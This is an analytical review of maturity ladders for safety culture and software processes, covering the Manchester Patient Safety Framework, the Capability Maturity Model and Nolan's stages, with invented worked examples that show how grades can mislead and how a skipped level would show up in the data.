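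Traits avoid some of the problems of stages because nobody has to decide whether a plant has moved from one stage to the next. But traits, like stages, can be hard to tell apart. When researchers surveyed 468 workers at a Spanish nuclear plant about the IAEA's earlier five characteristics, a single dimension fitted the answers better than five. Hudson's group had found much the same with the five-level ladder, where employees' answers divided mainly into good and bad. If workers have one general impression of their plant, managers can't reliably use a questionnaire to find out that communication is fine but decision-making is poor.

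The traits also lack the stage-by-stage advice that managers liked. For each stage, the 1998 guide listed practices to begin with, such as joint safety meetings at stage I and root cause analysis at stage II, so managers who had identified their plant's stage knew what to try first. It also warned against launching too many initiatives at once. The harmonized model describes only the healthy organization, and the IAEA says it is not a checklist, so a plant that is weak on twenty attributes must decide for itself which to tackle first.

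## The Manchester Patient Safety Framework in healthcare

In 2006 the University of Manchester published the Manchester Patient Safety Framework (MaPSaF), a five-level ladder for British hospitals. Dianne Parker, the psychologist who had interviewed oil executives with Hudson, developed it with colleagues in health research from an idea that Shell had funded. The framework keeps the oil industry's levels but is much less ambitious as a measurement. Health workers use it to discuss how their team deals with incidents that harmed patients or could have harmed them. Its designers ruled out using it to manage performance or to blame a team for an immature culture.

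### From oil companies to general practices

The first version was for primary care, which in Britain mainly means general practices, community nurses and pharmacies. Kirk, Parker and colleagues (2007), in *Patient safety culture in primary care*, drew up a list of dimensions from published research and sent it to five national experts for comment. They then interviewed 30 clinicians and managers from six primary care trusts, the local bodies that ran NHS services outside hospitals at the time. The interviewer explained the five levels and asked them to describe an organization at each level on each dimension.

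The interviewees easily described the reactive and calculative levels, and some thought most of primary care was at those levels. They had more trouble describing the lowest level, pathological, and the highest, generative. Many considered the generative level unattainable, while some doubted that a pathological organization could exist in a health service that monitored performance so closely. One found the word "pathological" insulting.

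To adapt the framework for community pharmacies, the Manchester researchers held ten focus groups with 67 pharmacists and support staff, who thought that most pharmacies were pathological, the lowest level. One participant could not think of any pharmacy above it. Pharmacies may have been much worse than general practices, or the two groups may have understood the lowest level differently. The researchers were testing whether people recognized the descriptions from experience, so their results cannot show which explanation is right.

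Like the oil executives, the interviewees described levels that the researchers had already chosen. But the healthcare researchers also talked to frontline staff and changed the descriptions in response, for example by saying more about patients.

The primary care version has nine dimensions, the pharmacy version eight and the hospital version ten. The hospital version, the *Manchester Patient Safety Framework* (Parker, Kirk and colleagues, 2006), covers continuous improvement, the priority given to safety, the causes of errors, recording incidents, evaluating them, learning from them, communication, personnel management, training and teamwork. The designers considered an eleventh dimension for patient involvement but worked it into the other ten.

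### One dimension at five levels

The table summarizes the hospital version's entries for recording incidents. The levels have letters, and the middle one is called bureaucratic, as in Westrum's work.

| Level | Recording incidents |
|---|---|
| A: Pathological | Reporting is haphazard. Managers know little about incidents until a serious one happens or a solicitor writes to them. They victimize and discipline individuals. |
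| B: Reactive | A basic reporting system exists, but nobody encourages staff to use it or analyses the few data it collects. Staff fear blame. |
| C: Bureaucratic | A central, anonymous system puts great emphasis on filling in forms. Managers encourage reports, but staff do not feel safe making them. |
| D: Proactive | Staff feel safe reporting everything, including incidents they prevented. Reporting is easy, and managers look for trends. |
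| E: Generative | Reporting is second nature because staff trust the investigations. Patients report incidents too, and the organization also records good practice. |

Each entry combines several statements, which may not all be true of the same ward. A ward whose central system is full of forms, but whose nurses feel safe using it, fits partly under C and partly under D. Two nurses who agree on these facts could still choose different levels because one gives more weight to the forms and the other to how safe the nurses feel.

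The descriptions of the upper levels also include tools from the National Patient Safety Agency (NPSA), the NHS body that endorsed the framework. At level D, the organization encourages staff to report to the agency's national database. Before suspending anyone, managers analyse how far the system was at fault, for example with the agency's Incident Decision Tree. Hospitals could therefore reach a higher level partly by adopting the agency's tools, and users in other countries would have to rewrite these descriptions.

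### How a workshop runs

The hospital version asks staff to grade alone and then discuss the results as a team. A plan for a trial in general practice, *Cluster randomized, controlled trial on patient safety improvement in general practice*, adds a step in which they compare their choices in pairs. A workshop that includes this step goes as follows:

1. A facilitator introduces patient safety and explains why people make mistakes.
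2. Each person reads the five descriptions of a dimension and privately chooses the one that fits best, marking T for the team or O for the whole organization. Anyone who cannot decide between two may tick both.
3. Pairs compare their choices and try to agree.
4. The whole team discusses the dimension, asks why staff groups differ, and tries to reach a consensus.
5. Where the team is weak, it reads the descriptions of higher levels, asks what prevents it from working like that, and writes an action plan.

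The order matters because the first person to speak in a meeting tends to influence everyone else. A healthcare assistant who has written down B has at least decided what she thinks before the consultant says D. Talking to one colleague first may also make it easier for her to disagree in front of the whole group.

The last part of step 4 is riskier because, as in a Hearts and Minds workshop, a senior person can sway the grade. The facilitator should record the private grades, because the consensus may reflect who dominates the team more than how the team handles incidents.

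### Six people grade a ward

Suppose six people grade how their hospital ward records incidents on a scale from A, counted as 1, to E, counted as 5, and grade it again six months later.

| Rater | First workshop | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant | 5 | 3 |
| Ward manager | 4 | 3 |
| Day nurse | 4 | 4 |
| First night nurse | 2 | 3 |
| Second night nurse | 2 | 3 |
| Healthcare assistant, nights | 1 | 2 |
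| **Average** | **3** | **3** |

On one ward, the average rating is 3, although nobody chose that level. On the next ward, all six people chose 3, so the average is the same. A manager who saw only the averages would send both wards the same advice.

When the six start talking, the night nurses say they have filed reports for a year and never heard back. This surprises the ward manager, who goes through every report at a meeting on Tuesday afternoons, when the night staff are asleep. The healthcare assistant says she stopped reporting after a colleague got a warning for admitting a mistake. The manager starts going through the reports at the morning handover once a week, so the night nurses now hear back. Getting the assistant to report again will take longer, because she has to see someone report a mistake without getting into trouble.

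Six months later, the average is still 3. The consultant and the manager have lowered their grades because they now know about the night shift, and the night staff have raised theirs because they get answers. Anyone evaluating the workshop by the average would conclude that it had achieved nothing.

Kirk and her colleagues tried the primary care version of the framework in 14 focus groups of 3 to 12 people, and junior staff consistently graded their trust lower than senior staff did. The juniors thought their managers had too little hands-on experience and passed information down inconsistently. The seniors thought the juniors did not know how much work was going on. Both explanations could be true, and a trust would respond to each differently.

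Participants also always rated their own team above the trust as a whole. They may have somewhat overrated their own teams, since most of a trust's staff work in similar ones.

Team members may disagree only because the descriptions are mixed, or because a new nurse has never seen anyone handle a report. Agreement can also mislead, because colleagues may share a mistaken belief. The team can discover these problems by asking people why they chose a level, but not from an average alone.

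### A hospital without the discussion

Hamilton Health Sciences, a hospital organization in Canada, used the levels in a questionnaire, without a workshop. *Assessment of Safety Culture Maturity in a Hospital Setting* (Law, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2010) describes the questionnaire, which researchers in Britain and Canada had developed from the framework. It has 24 questions, each with five statements in mixed order, and respondents choose the statement that best describes their unit. During testing, the developers dropped some questions because health workers did not agree on how to rank the statements. Agreement on the order of the remaining statements is therefore partly a result of this selection.

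The researchers gave the questionnaire to 360 staff in four programmes, and 163 returned it. They assigned each dimension the highest level that at least 66 per cent of respondents had chosen or exceeded. Three dimensions were rated proactive (the priority given to safety, evaluating incidents, and teamwork), six were rated bureaucratic, and one, personnel management, was rated reactive. On the invented ward, the same rule would give level 2 at the first workshop, because five of the six raters chose level 2 or above but only three chose level 3 or above.

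The recording incidents dimension missed the proactive level by 0.16 percentage points, so one higher answer could have moved it up. Teamwork reached that level with 71 per cent, but nurses made up 63 per cent of the respondents and only about four doctors replied, so the hospital could not tell whether its doctors and nurses had the same view of their teamwork. Law and colleagues acknowledge that results might differ considerably between the programmes and professions they combined.

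Hospital leaders liked the summaries because they showed areas for improvement. That is a reasonable use of a survey, but respondents did not have to explain their answers to colleagues, so the leaders knew which areas had low grades but not why.

Later writers also credited the framework with testing done on the questionnaire. *Patient safety culture in a district hospital in South Africa* cites the Canadian article by Law and colleagues for the claim that researchers had tested and validated the Manchester framework in hospitals in Canada and Britain. Law and colleagues made that claim about their questionnaire, and added that it still needed further statistical testing.

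### General practices and pharmacies

Wallis and Dovey (2011), in *Assessing patient safety culture in New Zealand primary care*, tried an adapted version of the framework twice, three months apart, in 12 general practices in Dunedin. Everyone present individually graded the practice on nine dimensions, then the group discussed each dimension and chose a grade for the whole practice. This took about an hour. Most participants found it acceptable and useful, and some practices made changes as a result. Some people in smaller practices thought the systems described at the higher levels were unnecessary. They may have been right, since three people who work closely together hardly need a formal procedure for passing on lessons.

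The most detailed study, *Organizational conditions for engagement in quality and safety improvement* (Phipps, Jones and colleagues, 2018), followed ten community pharmacies in north-west England for a year. The researchers held workshops with 50 staff at the start, after six months and after twelve, and visited the pharmacies in between. After a pilot, they replaced the level names with numbers so that words like "pathological" would not bias answers. They also made the grades anonymous before showing them to the group and pointed out the dimensions on which people disagreed.

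Some pharmacies acted on what they discussed. One put up a whiteboard because staff had trouble passing on information about stock and unfinished work. Another moved some of its work to a second, quieter dispensary, away from the telephone. But about half of the pharmacies changed little or nothing. Staff at two of them said their problems came from a lack of resources, which only head office could fix. At a third pharmacy, the pharmacist stayed at the counter during the workshop and called to the others to hurry up.

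Staff did not always speak frankly in the discussions. At the pharmacy with the second dispensary, some said little in the first workshop because they expected colleagues to react badly, but they spoke more in later ones. At the pharmacy with the whiteboard, staff were still telling each other about near misses informally at the end of the year instead of using the company's reporting system, partly because they feared getting one another into trouble. The workshop had exposed the problem, but the staff could not change how the company treated reports.

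To explain which pharmacies changed, Phipps and colleagues used research on how individuals change their behaviour rather than the framework's five levels. Hudson had borrowed similar research for Shell. The pharmacies that did best tended to have committed managers whose staff trusted them. The workshops may have helped these pharmacies, but some of the trust was probably there already.

None of these studies measured harm to patients. In the pharmacies, the closest thing to a patient outcome was one pharmacist's impression that fewer errors happened during a new early shift, when the phones were quiet. Nobody had analysed the error reports in detail.

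### Why the NPSA endorsed it, and what followed

The NPSA had made building a safety culture the first step in its guide *Seven steps to patient safety*, but many health workers had never heard the term "safety culture". The framework explained the idea through descriptions of ordinary work and needed only a facilitator from the hospital's own staff. It also suited the NPSA, which relied on people reporting incidents to its national database and had no regulatory powers. The agency distributed the framework across the NHS with a guide for facilitators.

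The framework lost its national sponsor when the government abolished the NPSA in 2012, but it is still available. An online library of safety materials lists the NPSA's *Manchester Patient Safety Framework* (2006), with versions for mental health and ambulance teams, and the Centre for Pharmacoepidemiology and Drug Safety's *Research tools* offers the pharmacy version for download. EURIPA, a European network of rural practitioners, adapted the framework for rural practices. A 2019 research plan, *Infection prevention control and organisational patient safety culture*, proposed 90-minute workshops with 10 to 12 staff at two hospitals, and said staff would be told that the exercise was not performance management.

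National guidance has moved from stages towards themes, much as the nuclear industry moved from stages to traits. NHS England's *Improving patient safety culture* arranges its advice under headings such as teamwork, communication and just culture. The Royal College of Nursing's *Safety culture* still mentions the Manchester framework, but describes it as a survey tool for gathering staff feedback and leaves out the discussion that was its main purpose.

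### Conversation and score

There is reasonable evidence that the framework prompts useful conversations. People understood the descriptions, found that colleagues saw things differently, and in some workplaces made specific changes. The grades have much less support. The pharmacy version's developers acknowledged that they still had to examine its reliability and validity, and the Canadian results show how much a level can depend on the rule for calculating it.

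The designers do not separate the two as strictly as their warning about performance management suggests, because they also recommend the framework for evaluating specific attempts to change a team's safety culture. That use requires a grade to mean the same thing before and after, but a workshop can change how people grade by teaching them what is going on, as it did for the consultant on the invented ward. A team would do better to check whether the changes it agreed on are still in place after six months. By that test, the workshops failed at about half of the ten pharmacies, which would be easy to miss if any lively discussion counted as a success.

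If the conversation is what matters, teams may not need the levels. NHS Education for Scotland's *Safety Culture Cards* (2023) cover similar subjects, including teamwork, reporting and leadership, and a group can discuss them however it likes. Teams using the cards don't have to argue about whether a ward is a C or a D, or call a workplace pathological. However, the grid's five descriptions show what a better ward would look like, and each person has to choose one privately, so even a quiet nurse who might nod along in a discussion records a view. Hospitals could find out which works better by giving some wards the grid and others the cards, then counting the changes that last.

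Both methods need managers who will listen to staff and an hour when staff can stop work. Most of the pharmacies tried to fit the workshops around dispensing. At one, the pharmacist never left the counter, though that pharmacy probably had the most to discuss.

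## The Capability Maturity Model in software engineering

Unlike the Manchester framework, the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) for software came out of purchasing. The US government wanted to know which contractors could deliver working software on time. Researchers have tested the CMM more thoroughly than the safety ladders, partly because software firms have more failures to count, and a single project can easily have a hundred recorded defects. But the CMM grades how a firm organizes its work, not how it deals with danger, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety culture.

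### From IBM to the Defense Department

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) is a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, funded by the US Defense Department. According to *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993), the SEI began work on what became the model in November 1986, after a request for a way to assess the government's software contractors. Watts Humphrey, who led the work, had come from IBM, where his colleagues had adapted Crosby's quality grid to software. In 1987 the SEI released a short description of the levels and a questionnaire. Many companies treated the questionnaire as if it were the whole model, so the SEI published a much fuller version in 1991 and revised it in 1993.

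Bill Curtis, who helped write the model, denies that it was originally meant for evaluating bidders. In *A Mature View of the CMM*, he says that Humphrey wanted to help companies improve, and that evaluating contractors became a second use when the Air Force asked for it. Either way, the SEI ended up with one set of levels for both purposes.

### The five levels

Each level above the first has several key process areas, which are groups of related activities that a firm has to carry out properly. There are 18 in all.

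| Level | How the firm works | Key process areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | People improvise, and success depends on who is on the project. | None |
| 2. Repeatable | Managers plan projects and track their cost and schedule, so the firm can repeat earlier successes on similar projects. | Requirements, project planning, project tracking, subcontractors, quality assurance, control of versions and changes |
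| 3. Defined | The firm has a documented standard process, which each project adapts. | Responsibility for the process, defining the process, training, integrated management, engineering, coordination between groups, peer reviews |
| 4. Managed | The firm measures its work and products, and keeps the results within numerical limits. | Quantitative control of the process, software quality management |
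| 5. Optimizing | The firm uses its measurements to remove the causes of defects and test new methods. | Defect prevention, technology change, process change |

The SEI ordered the levels so that each prepares a firm for the next. A project with an impossible deadline soon drops its peer reviews, in which programmers check one another's work, so managers should learn to set realistic deadlines before the firm relies on reviews. Measurements from different projects are hard to compare if each project works in its own way, so a standard process comes before measurement. A firm whose results vary widely cannot tell whether a new method has helped, so reducing that variation comes before trying new methods.

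This is a better argument for sequence than Hudson's because it describes what goes wrong when a firm tries a practice too early, but it is still not a finding. Levels 4 and 5, the top of the scale, had very little evidence behind them. In 1993, Paulk and colleagues called these levels "relatively unknown territory" and said that their definitions were based partly on analogy with other industries.

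### How an appraisal assigns a level

An appraisal has six steps:

1. The organizers choose a team of experienced software professionals and train them.
2. Representatives of the site fill in the questionnaire.
3. The team tallies the answers and picks out areas to investigate.
4. The team visits the site, interviews staff and reads documents.
5. It lists the site's strengths and weaknesses.
6. It draws up a profile of the key process areas that the site has and has not satisfied.

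Each area has several goals, and a site must meet all of them to satisfy the area. For example, one goal of project planning is that staff document their estimates so that managers can use them to plan and track the project. The site's level is the highest one for which it satisfies every area at that level and below. A site that fails one of the six areas at level 2 is therefore at level 1, even if it satisfies the other 17 areas.

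Paulk and colleagues say that teams can apply the method reliably, but warn that two appraisals of the same company may give different results because their scope or purpose differs. One team may look at a whole division and another at a single product line. When a company wants to improve, the team holds open discussions with its staff, while a team working for a buyer looks for documents that prove what the company does.

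### Mean and minimum

Suppose an assessor grades a software firm from 1 to 5 in five areas and gives it 5 for planning, 5 for peer reviews, 3 for training, 1 for version control and 1 for testing. The mean grade is 3. If every area must reach a level before the firm can hold it, the firm is at level 1. Taking the most common grade, as Britain's rail regulator does within a single criterion, would produce a tie between 1 and 5.

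Taking the mean lets strengths in some areas make up for weaknesses in others. That may be reasonable for training and peer reviews, since reviewers can teach new programmers a lot, but not for version control, because good planning does not help a firm that has shipped the wrong version of its program.

The mean also depends on the distance between levels, and Paulk and colleagues claim only that the levels form an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the distances between them. Renumbering the top level from 5 to 10 would keep the order and leave the firm's minimum at level 1, but it would raise the firm's mean from 3 to 5, which is above level 4 on the new scale.

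The minimum can hide progress. The firm could raise its testing from 1 to 5 and remain at level 1 because of version control, so a manager who reports only the level cannot show the improvement. The minimum is also sensitive to assessors' mistakes. A firm that deserves level 3 has to pass 13 key process areas. If the assessors wrongly fail a satisfactory area one time in twenty, and their mistakes are independent, the firm has only a 51 per cent chance of being rated level 3 (0.95 to the power of 13) and a 26 per cent chance of being rated level 1.

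Buyers and managers therefore need different measures, and the mean grade is of little use to either. A buyer who could lose all the work on a contract to a single weakness should look at the lowest grade, while a manager who wants to know whether last year's effort helped should look at the separate grades.

### Staged and continuous forms

Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), which replaced the CMM in 2002, combined the software model with others, including one for systems engineering, and came in two forms. The Software Engineering Institute's *Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), Version 1.1* (2001) sets out the staged form, in which the whole organization gets one maturity level from 1 to 5. In the continuous form, a company chooses the process areas that matter to it and gets a separate capability level for each, from 0 to 5 in that version.

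In the continuous form, the firm in the example would keep its five grades, which would show that its problems were version control and testing. A company can also convert its grades into a single maturity level. To reach maturity level 3, it needs at least capability level 3 in every process area assigned to maturity levels 2 and 3, so the conversion brings back the rule that every area must pass.

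The SEI had already tried to steer buyers away from the single number. Curtis says it trained its evaluators to compare the risks of hiring each bidder, using a profile of strengths and weaknesses, instead of scoring levels. Judy Bamberger, who had worked on the CMM, wrote that she and her clients ignored maturity levels and ratings (Bamberger, 1997). Walker Royce, an executive at the software company Rational, supported the spirit of the original model but thought people had misused it too often, and he welcomed CMMI as an improvement (Royce, in *CMM vs. CMMI*).

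### Do higher levels go with better software?

Paulk and colleagues predicted that as firms mature, they miss their targets by less, their results vary less between projects, and they produce better software faster and more cheaply. Much of the early evidence came from companies describing their own programmes. For example, Diaz and Sligo (1997) report that Raytheon, an American defence contractor, saved $4.48 million in 1990 by investing $0.58 million and doubled its productivity.

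In a survey that James Herbsleb and colleagues published in 1997, respondents said that improving their processes, as measured by the CMM, had significantly reduced defects. The survey was broader evidence than one company's accounts, but it relied on respondents' beliefs, and those who had spent years on an improvement programme had a motive to believe that it had worked.

Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, instead used project records from 30 software products at one large IT firm. They found that higher maturity went with better quality. Higher maturity took extra effort, but having fewer defects to fix saved more, so products from higher levels took less time and work overall. Clark (2000), in *Quantifying the effects of process improvement on effort*, tried to separate the effect of maturity from that of other improvements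 firms make at the same time. In a sample of 161 projects, moving up one level reduced development effort by 4 to 11 per cent. If the effect were the same at every step, moving from level 1 to level 5 would save 15 to 37 per cent, less than the 50 per cent implied by Raytheon's doubled productivity.

### Twenty years at one firm

Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011), in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, examined whether maturity prevents the most severe defects. There was some reason to doubt this because, after a nine-year improvement programme at Hewlett-Packard, defects per line of code had fallen to a sixth of their earlier level, but critical and serious defects only to two fifths.

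The researchers followed an IT company that spent 20 years building an inventory system of 7.7 million lines of code for one customer. Outside teams appraised the company about every two years at first. It rose from level 1 to level 3 in twelve years, fell back to level 2 in the thirteenth, returned to level 3 a year later and finished at level 5. The records contained 6,190 defects that testers found before the customer accepted the software and 1,355 that users found afterwards. The researchers counted a defect as severe if it crashed the system or disabled an important function.

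They then estimated the chance that a defect was severe, allowing for the project's size and complexity and the clarity of the customer's requirements. The table gives their estimates for projects at level 1 and level 5.

| Type of project | Severe share of defects found before acceptance | Severe share of defects found in use |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 64% at level 1, 53% at level 5 | 80% at level 1, 26% at level 5 |
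| Small | 58% at level 1, 61% at level 5 | 79% at level 1, 33% at level 5 |
| Large | 69% at level 1, 44% at level 5 | 81% at level 1, 20% at level 5 |
| Simple | 61% at level 1, 60% at level 5 | 77% at level 1, 37% at level 5 |
| Complex | 66% at level 1, 45% at level 5 | 83% at level 1, 17% at level 5 |

The benefit was largest in projects that needed the most coordination. Before acceptance, small and simple projects and those with vague requirements gained almost nothing from the higher levels. Some staff in small general practices similarly doubted the value of the upper levels of the Manchester framework.

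The findings for defects in use are much stronger than those for defects found earlier. The unadjusted correlation between the firm's level and the severity of defects found before acceptance was −0.009, practically zero. A benefit appeared only after the researchers adjusted for the greater complexity of later projects. That adjustment is sensible, but it makes the result depend on how well the firm and its customer rated complexity on a scale from 1 to 5. For defects found in use, the unadjusted correlation was −0.15.

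These figures are also shares of recorded defects, not numbers of severe ones. If a more mature firm records more trivial faults, its severe share falls even if users have just as many crashes. Earlier studies found that the total number of defects falls as firms mature, so better recording is probably not the whole explanation.

A bigger difficulty is that the firm's level mostly rose with time. Over those 20 years, its programmers also got to know the system and the customer, and their tools presumably improved. The fall to level 2 is a useful check, and according to the study the share of severe defects was higher when the level was lower, but the fall lasted only about a year. The study covers thousands of defects but follows only one firm.

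Harter and colleagues also treat the levels as equally spaced numbers. A project that spent six months at level 2 and six at level 3 counts as 2.5, although there is no such level. They also say a firm moves up when it satisfies a "preponderance" of the key process areas, which is looser than the SEI's rule. If the appraisers applied the looser rule, a level 3 in this study may not be the same as a level 3 elsewhere.

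The other evidence has similar limits. A related paper by Harter and Slaughter used 12 years of records from the systems integration division of an IT company. The 20-year study also used such a division, so the two probably describe the same firm and should not count as independent confirmation. Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects, all at level 5, from four organizations. They found that most of the usual influences on effort, quality and schedule mattered less at that level, but they had no lower-level projects of their own for comparison.

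### Who volunteers

Some firms in studies of the CMM ask for an appraisal because their managers already want to improve, and others because a government customer expects it, so the firms studied are not a random sample. Diaz and Sligo write that the CMM makes a difference "in those organizations committed to improvement", but those are also the firms most likely to improve without it.

Firms whose programmes fail are less likely to write about them. Suppose 100 firms start a programme and 30 achieve lasting gains. If 20 of those 30 and 7 of the other 70 publish an account, 74 per cent of the published accounts report success, although only 30 per cent of the programmes succeeded.

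Curtis admits that many organizations "have failed to achieve lasting gains" after an assessment. He blames poor execution and a lack of executive support, and he may be right in many cases. But if the model is credited with every success and managers are blamed for every failure, no result can count against the model. A fair test would include all the firms that started using it. Curtis says that the SEI wanted to run a controlled experiment but found few volunteers for the control group.

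A firm could have avoided this problem by starting the programme in a randomly chosen half of its divisions and in the rest two years later. The later divisions would have served as the control group, and none would have missed the programme.

### Bach's objections and Curtis's reply

The best-known critic of the CMM is James Bach, a specialist in software processes who had worked at Apple and Borland. In *The Immaturity of CMM* (1994), he argues that the model is one group's opinion about good practice and that another group of experts could have written a different one with equal authority. Curtis replies that more than 500 professionals reviewed each version, and that the principles had worked in other industries. His reply answers the charge that a few theorists invented the model, but agreement among reviewers does not show that the levels are in the right order.

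Bach also thinks that the CMM undervalues talent. He says that nobody has written down a process that lets an ordinary person play consistently good chess, and that software problems are at least as hard. Curtis says that the model deals with coordination among talented people, who still fail when managers give them impossible deadlines or keep changing the requirements. The 20-year study gives some support to both, since maturity helped most on large and complex projects and Bach was mainly defending small, inventive teams.

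His strongest evidence was a list of successful companies. Apple, Microsoft and Borland rarely managed their requirements as formally as level 2 demands, so he placed them all at level 1, together with every failed start-up. Curtis replied that most personal computer software firms of the early 1980s had since disappeared, and that the survivors shipped late and offered weak guarantees. But he did not say what levels the failed firms were at. If nearly all of them were at level 1, like the survivors, the level cannot explain why some failed and others did not.

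Bach offers IBM as the opposite case. A member of a government audit team had told him that IBM scored high on maturity, yet its air traffic control project for the US government was a mess. Curtis says IBM officials blamed the failure on bypassing the company's standard processes to meet an unrealistic schedule. This explanation defends the processes but weakens the case for relying on the rating, because customers pay for a mature supplier so that it will follow its processes when the schedule is tight. The example is only one project, and Bach learned IBM's score secondhand.

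Bach and Curtis agree more than their tone suggests. Bach complains of "level envy", in which a company aims for the next level instead of better work. Curtis had heard executives chant "Level 5 by 1995!" and says that when a whole organization wants a higher rating, staff give rehearsed answers and the appraisal stops finding real problems. The Dutch contractors who need level 3 to keep a contract are under the same pressure. In a 1999 postscript, Bach accepted that the CMM was useful as a list of issues and objected only to treating it as a philosophy of software engineering. When he republished the article in 2019, he still thought the good CMM consultants he had met succeeded in spite of the model.

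Bach was also closer to Paulk and colleagues on skipping levels than he believed. He wrote that the CMM does not allow it, and he pointed out that Borland already reviewed finished projects to learn from its mistakes, which resembles a level 5 practice. Paulk and colleagues accept that a level 1 firm can use such practices profitably. They rule out only reaching a higher level without the lower ones, which their scoring rule makes impossible anyway.

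### Nolan's stage hypothesis

An earlier staged theory in computing was easier to prove wrong. In the 1970s Richard Nolan, a professor at Harvard Business School, proposed that organizations pass through a fixed series of stages as they adopt computers, at first four and in a later version six. In the first, *initiation*, a few departments use computers to cut costs. In the second, *contagion*, use spreads quickly and spending rises. In the third, *control*, managers respond with budgets and rules. The later stages lead to a mature organization that manages its data as a resource.

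Managers liked the theory because they could use it to anticipate what would come next. In *A critique of the stage hypothesis*, Benbasat and colleagues (1984) note that the theory had become popular with practitioners despite little formal evidence of its reliability. They reviewed seven empirical studies from the previous six years that tested hypotheses derived from it, and concluded that the results cast "considerable doubt" on the stages as an explanation of how computing grows.

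King and Kraemer (1984), in *Evolution and organizational information systems*, criticized Nolan's theory for assuming a direction of growth and an end state, and then describing organizations as moving towards it. In an earlier version of the paper, they say that such a theory is hard to test and does not explain well why particular changes happen. The only available test was to wait and see whether its predictions came true, and so far they had not. They still thought Nolan's stages were a useful way to organize thinking about computing.

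Nolan's theory had some support. Mahmood and Becker (1985), in *Effect of Organizational Maturity on End-Users' Satisfaction with Information Systems*, found that his measures of maturity were significantly related to user satisfaction, although each was a weak predictor by itself. Maturity could therefore be associated with better results even if organizations did not reach it in the order Nolan proposed.

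Researchers could check Nolan's theory against what organizations did next, but they can't check the order of the CMM's levels this way, because a firm can't be rated at one level without meeting the requirements of the levels below it. They can still test the SEI's reason for the order. They could compare firms that introduce peer reviews before learning to plan projects with firms that introduce them afterwards, and count how many in each group still hold reviews when a deadline is close.

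## Evidence on whether organizations move up the levels

The Capability Maturity Model's scoring rule makes it impossible to skip a level. Most safety ladders have no such rule, so researchers could look for companies that did not follow the claimed sequence. They could also check whether higher levels are better, whether assessors agree on grades, and whether companies on higher levels have fewer accidents.

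### What a skipped level would look like

In the 1940s the sociologist Louis Guttman developed a test of whether a set of questions forms a ladder. Almost every pupil who can do long division can also subtract, so a teacher who knows the hardest problem a pupil got right can usually predict that the pupil got the easier ones right too. Answers that follow this rule form a Guttman pattern.

Suppose an assessor wants to look for this pattern on a safety ladder at four sites. She would write a separate list of requirements for each level and check every list at every site.

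| Site | Meets level 2 | Meets level 3 | Meets level 4 | Meets level 5 | Fits the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| D | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

Site D resembles the invented solvent factory, where staff looked for problems before they happened but nobody kept up the audits and inspection schedules. If organizations cannot skip levels, sites like D should appear only when the assessor has made a mistake.

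Researchers usually allow for such mistakes by calculating reproducibility, the share of entries that fit the pattern. Here 15 of the 16 entries fit, or 94 per cent, which is above the customary threshold of 90. The ladder would pass even though one site in four broke its rule. Half of the entries were certain to fit, because every site meets level 2 and none meets level 5. A fair test would need many sites near the middle of the ladder and a report of how many of them broke the rule.

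Even a perfect pattern from a single visit would not show the order in which sites developed. Site C might have built up its near-miss reporting first and added the audits three years later. To find out, researchers have to check the same sites repeatedly and record which list each one completes first.

Assessors who use these ladders rarely collect data that could show whether organizations move through the levels in order. In a Hearts and Minds workshop, each participant marks one level for each aspect of the site, so nobody records whether the site also meets the description one level down. Dutch auditors compare a company only with the level it has applied for. *Exploring Safety Culture Maturity Models* (Imanudin, 2025) lists Mark Fleming's conditions for using his offshore ladder. Under these conditions, a company should already have an adequate safety management system and comply with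 the law, and most of its accidents should not come from technical failures. This is sensible advice for a consultant, since a company with faulty equipment should repair it before holding workshops on culture. But an assessor who follows it will never grade a company that involved its workers before it built its systems, and such a company could disprove the sequence.

The questionnaire study by Hudson's group came close to testing whether a site can skip a level, but it examined only whether employees' answers separated the levels. Goncalves Filho and Waterson checked the 41 publications they reviewed for evidence of reliability and four kinds of validity, but none of these checks would detect a skipped level. The evidence that higher levels are better is somewhat stronger, at least in the weak sense that people prefer them. Both oil workers and health workers could often tell better descriptions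 from worse ones, but this agreement does not show that each level builds on the one below.

### Grading the same organization twice

Andrew Hale, a safety scientist, said in a 2006 address at Delft University of Technology that people knew "little or nothing about whether it is indeed possible to mount that scale", or how to do it (quoted in Goncalves Filho and Waterson). He said they also had not decided whether every company should aim for the top, or whether it would be enough if most reached the calculative level. He called for longitudinal studies, which follow the same companies over time.

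Twelve years later, Goncalves Filho and Waterson were still asking for accounts of what happens after organizations use a ladder and how the results develop. The most recent review, *Safety culture maturity models in occupational safety and health* (Curti, Gallo and colleagues, 2025), suggests only modest progress. It covered 17 studies published between January 2021 and March 2024 and scored each on up to eight quality criteria. The criteria that studies most often missed were evaluating the effect of an intervention and testing validity or reliability.

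Some researchers have graded the same workplaces more than once. The New Zealand general practices used the Manchester framework twice in three months, and the English pharmacies used it three times in a year. Both periods are much shorter than the 8 to 10 years that DuPont's followers expect such a change to take. The software firm's 20-year record shows that an organization can rise on a ladder and slip back, but the scoring rule would have kept a skipped level from appearing in it.

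Another repeated measurement shows how hard it is to decide what counts as moving up a level. *Navigating the Safety Culture Construct* (Cooper, 2016), a review of 30 years of research, describes a study in which Cooper and a colleague gave employees a safety climate questionnaire twice, 12 months apart, and each time recorded how safely they worked. Answers and behaviour were related on each occasion, but only two topics, what managers did and how important people thought safety training was, were related to behaviour both times.

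Changes in answers and behaviour over the year matched poorly. In three of the six departments, answers improved more and behaviour less, and the reverse was true in two others. Only one clearly improved on both. A grid that describes attitudes and habits in the same cell would force an assessor to choose between them, so two reasonable assessors could disagree about whether those five departments had moved up.

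Grading mistakes can also look like movement. Suppose an assessor picks the right level 70 per cent of the time, one level too high 15 per cent of the time, and one too low 15 per cent of the time. If she visits 100 sites twice and none of them has changed, on average about 23 will appear to have climbed and another 23 to have slipped. About two of the apparent climbers will seem to have jumped two levels, which a researcher could mistake for proof that companies can skip a level. A study of movement therefore first has to establish how often the assessors are wrong.

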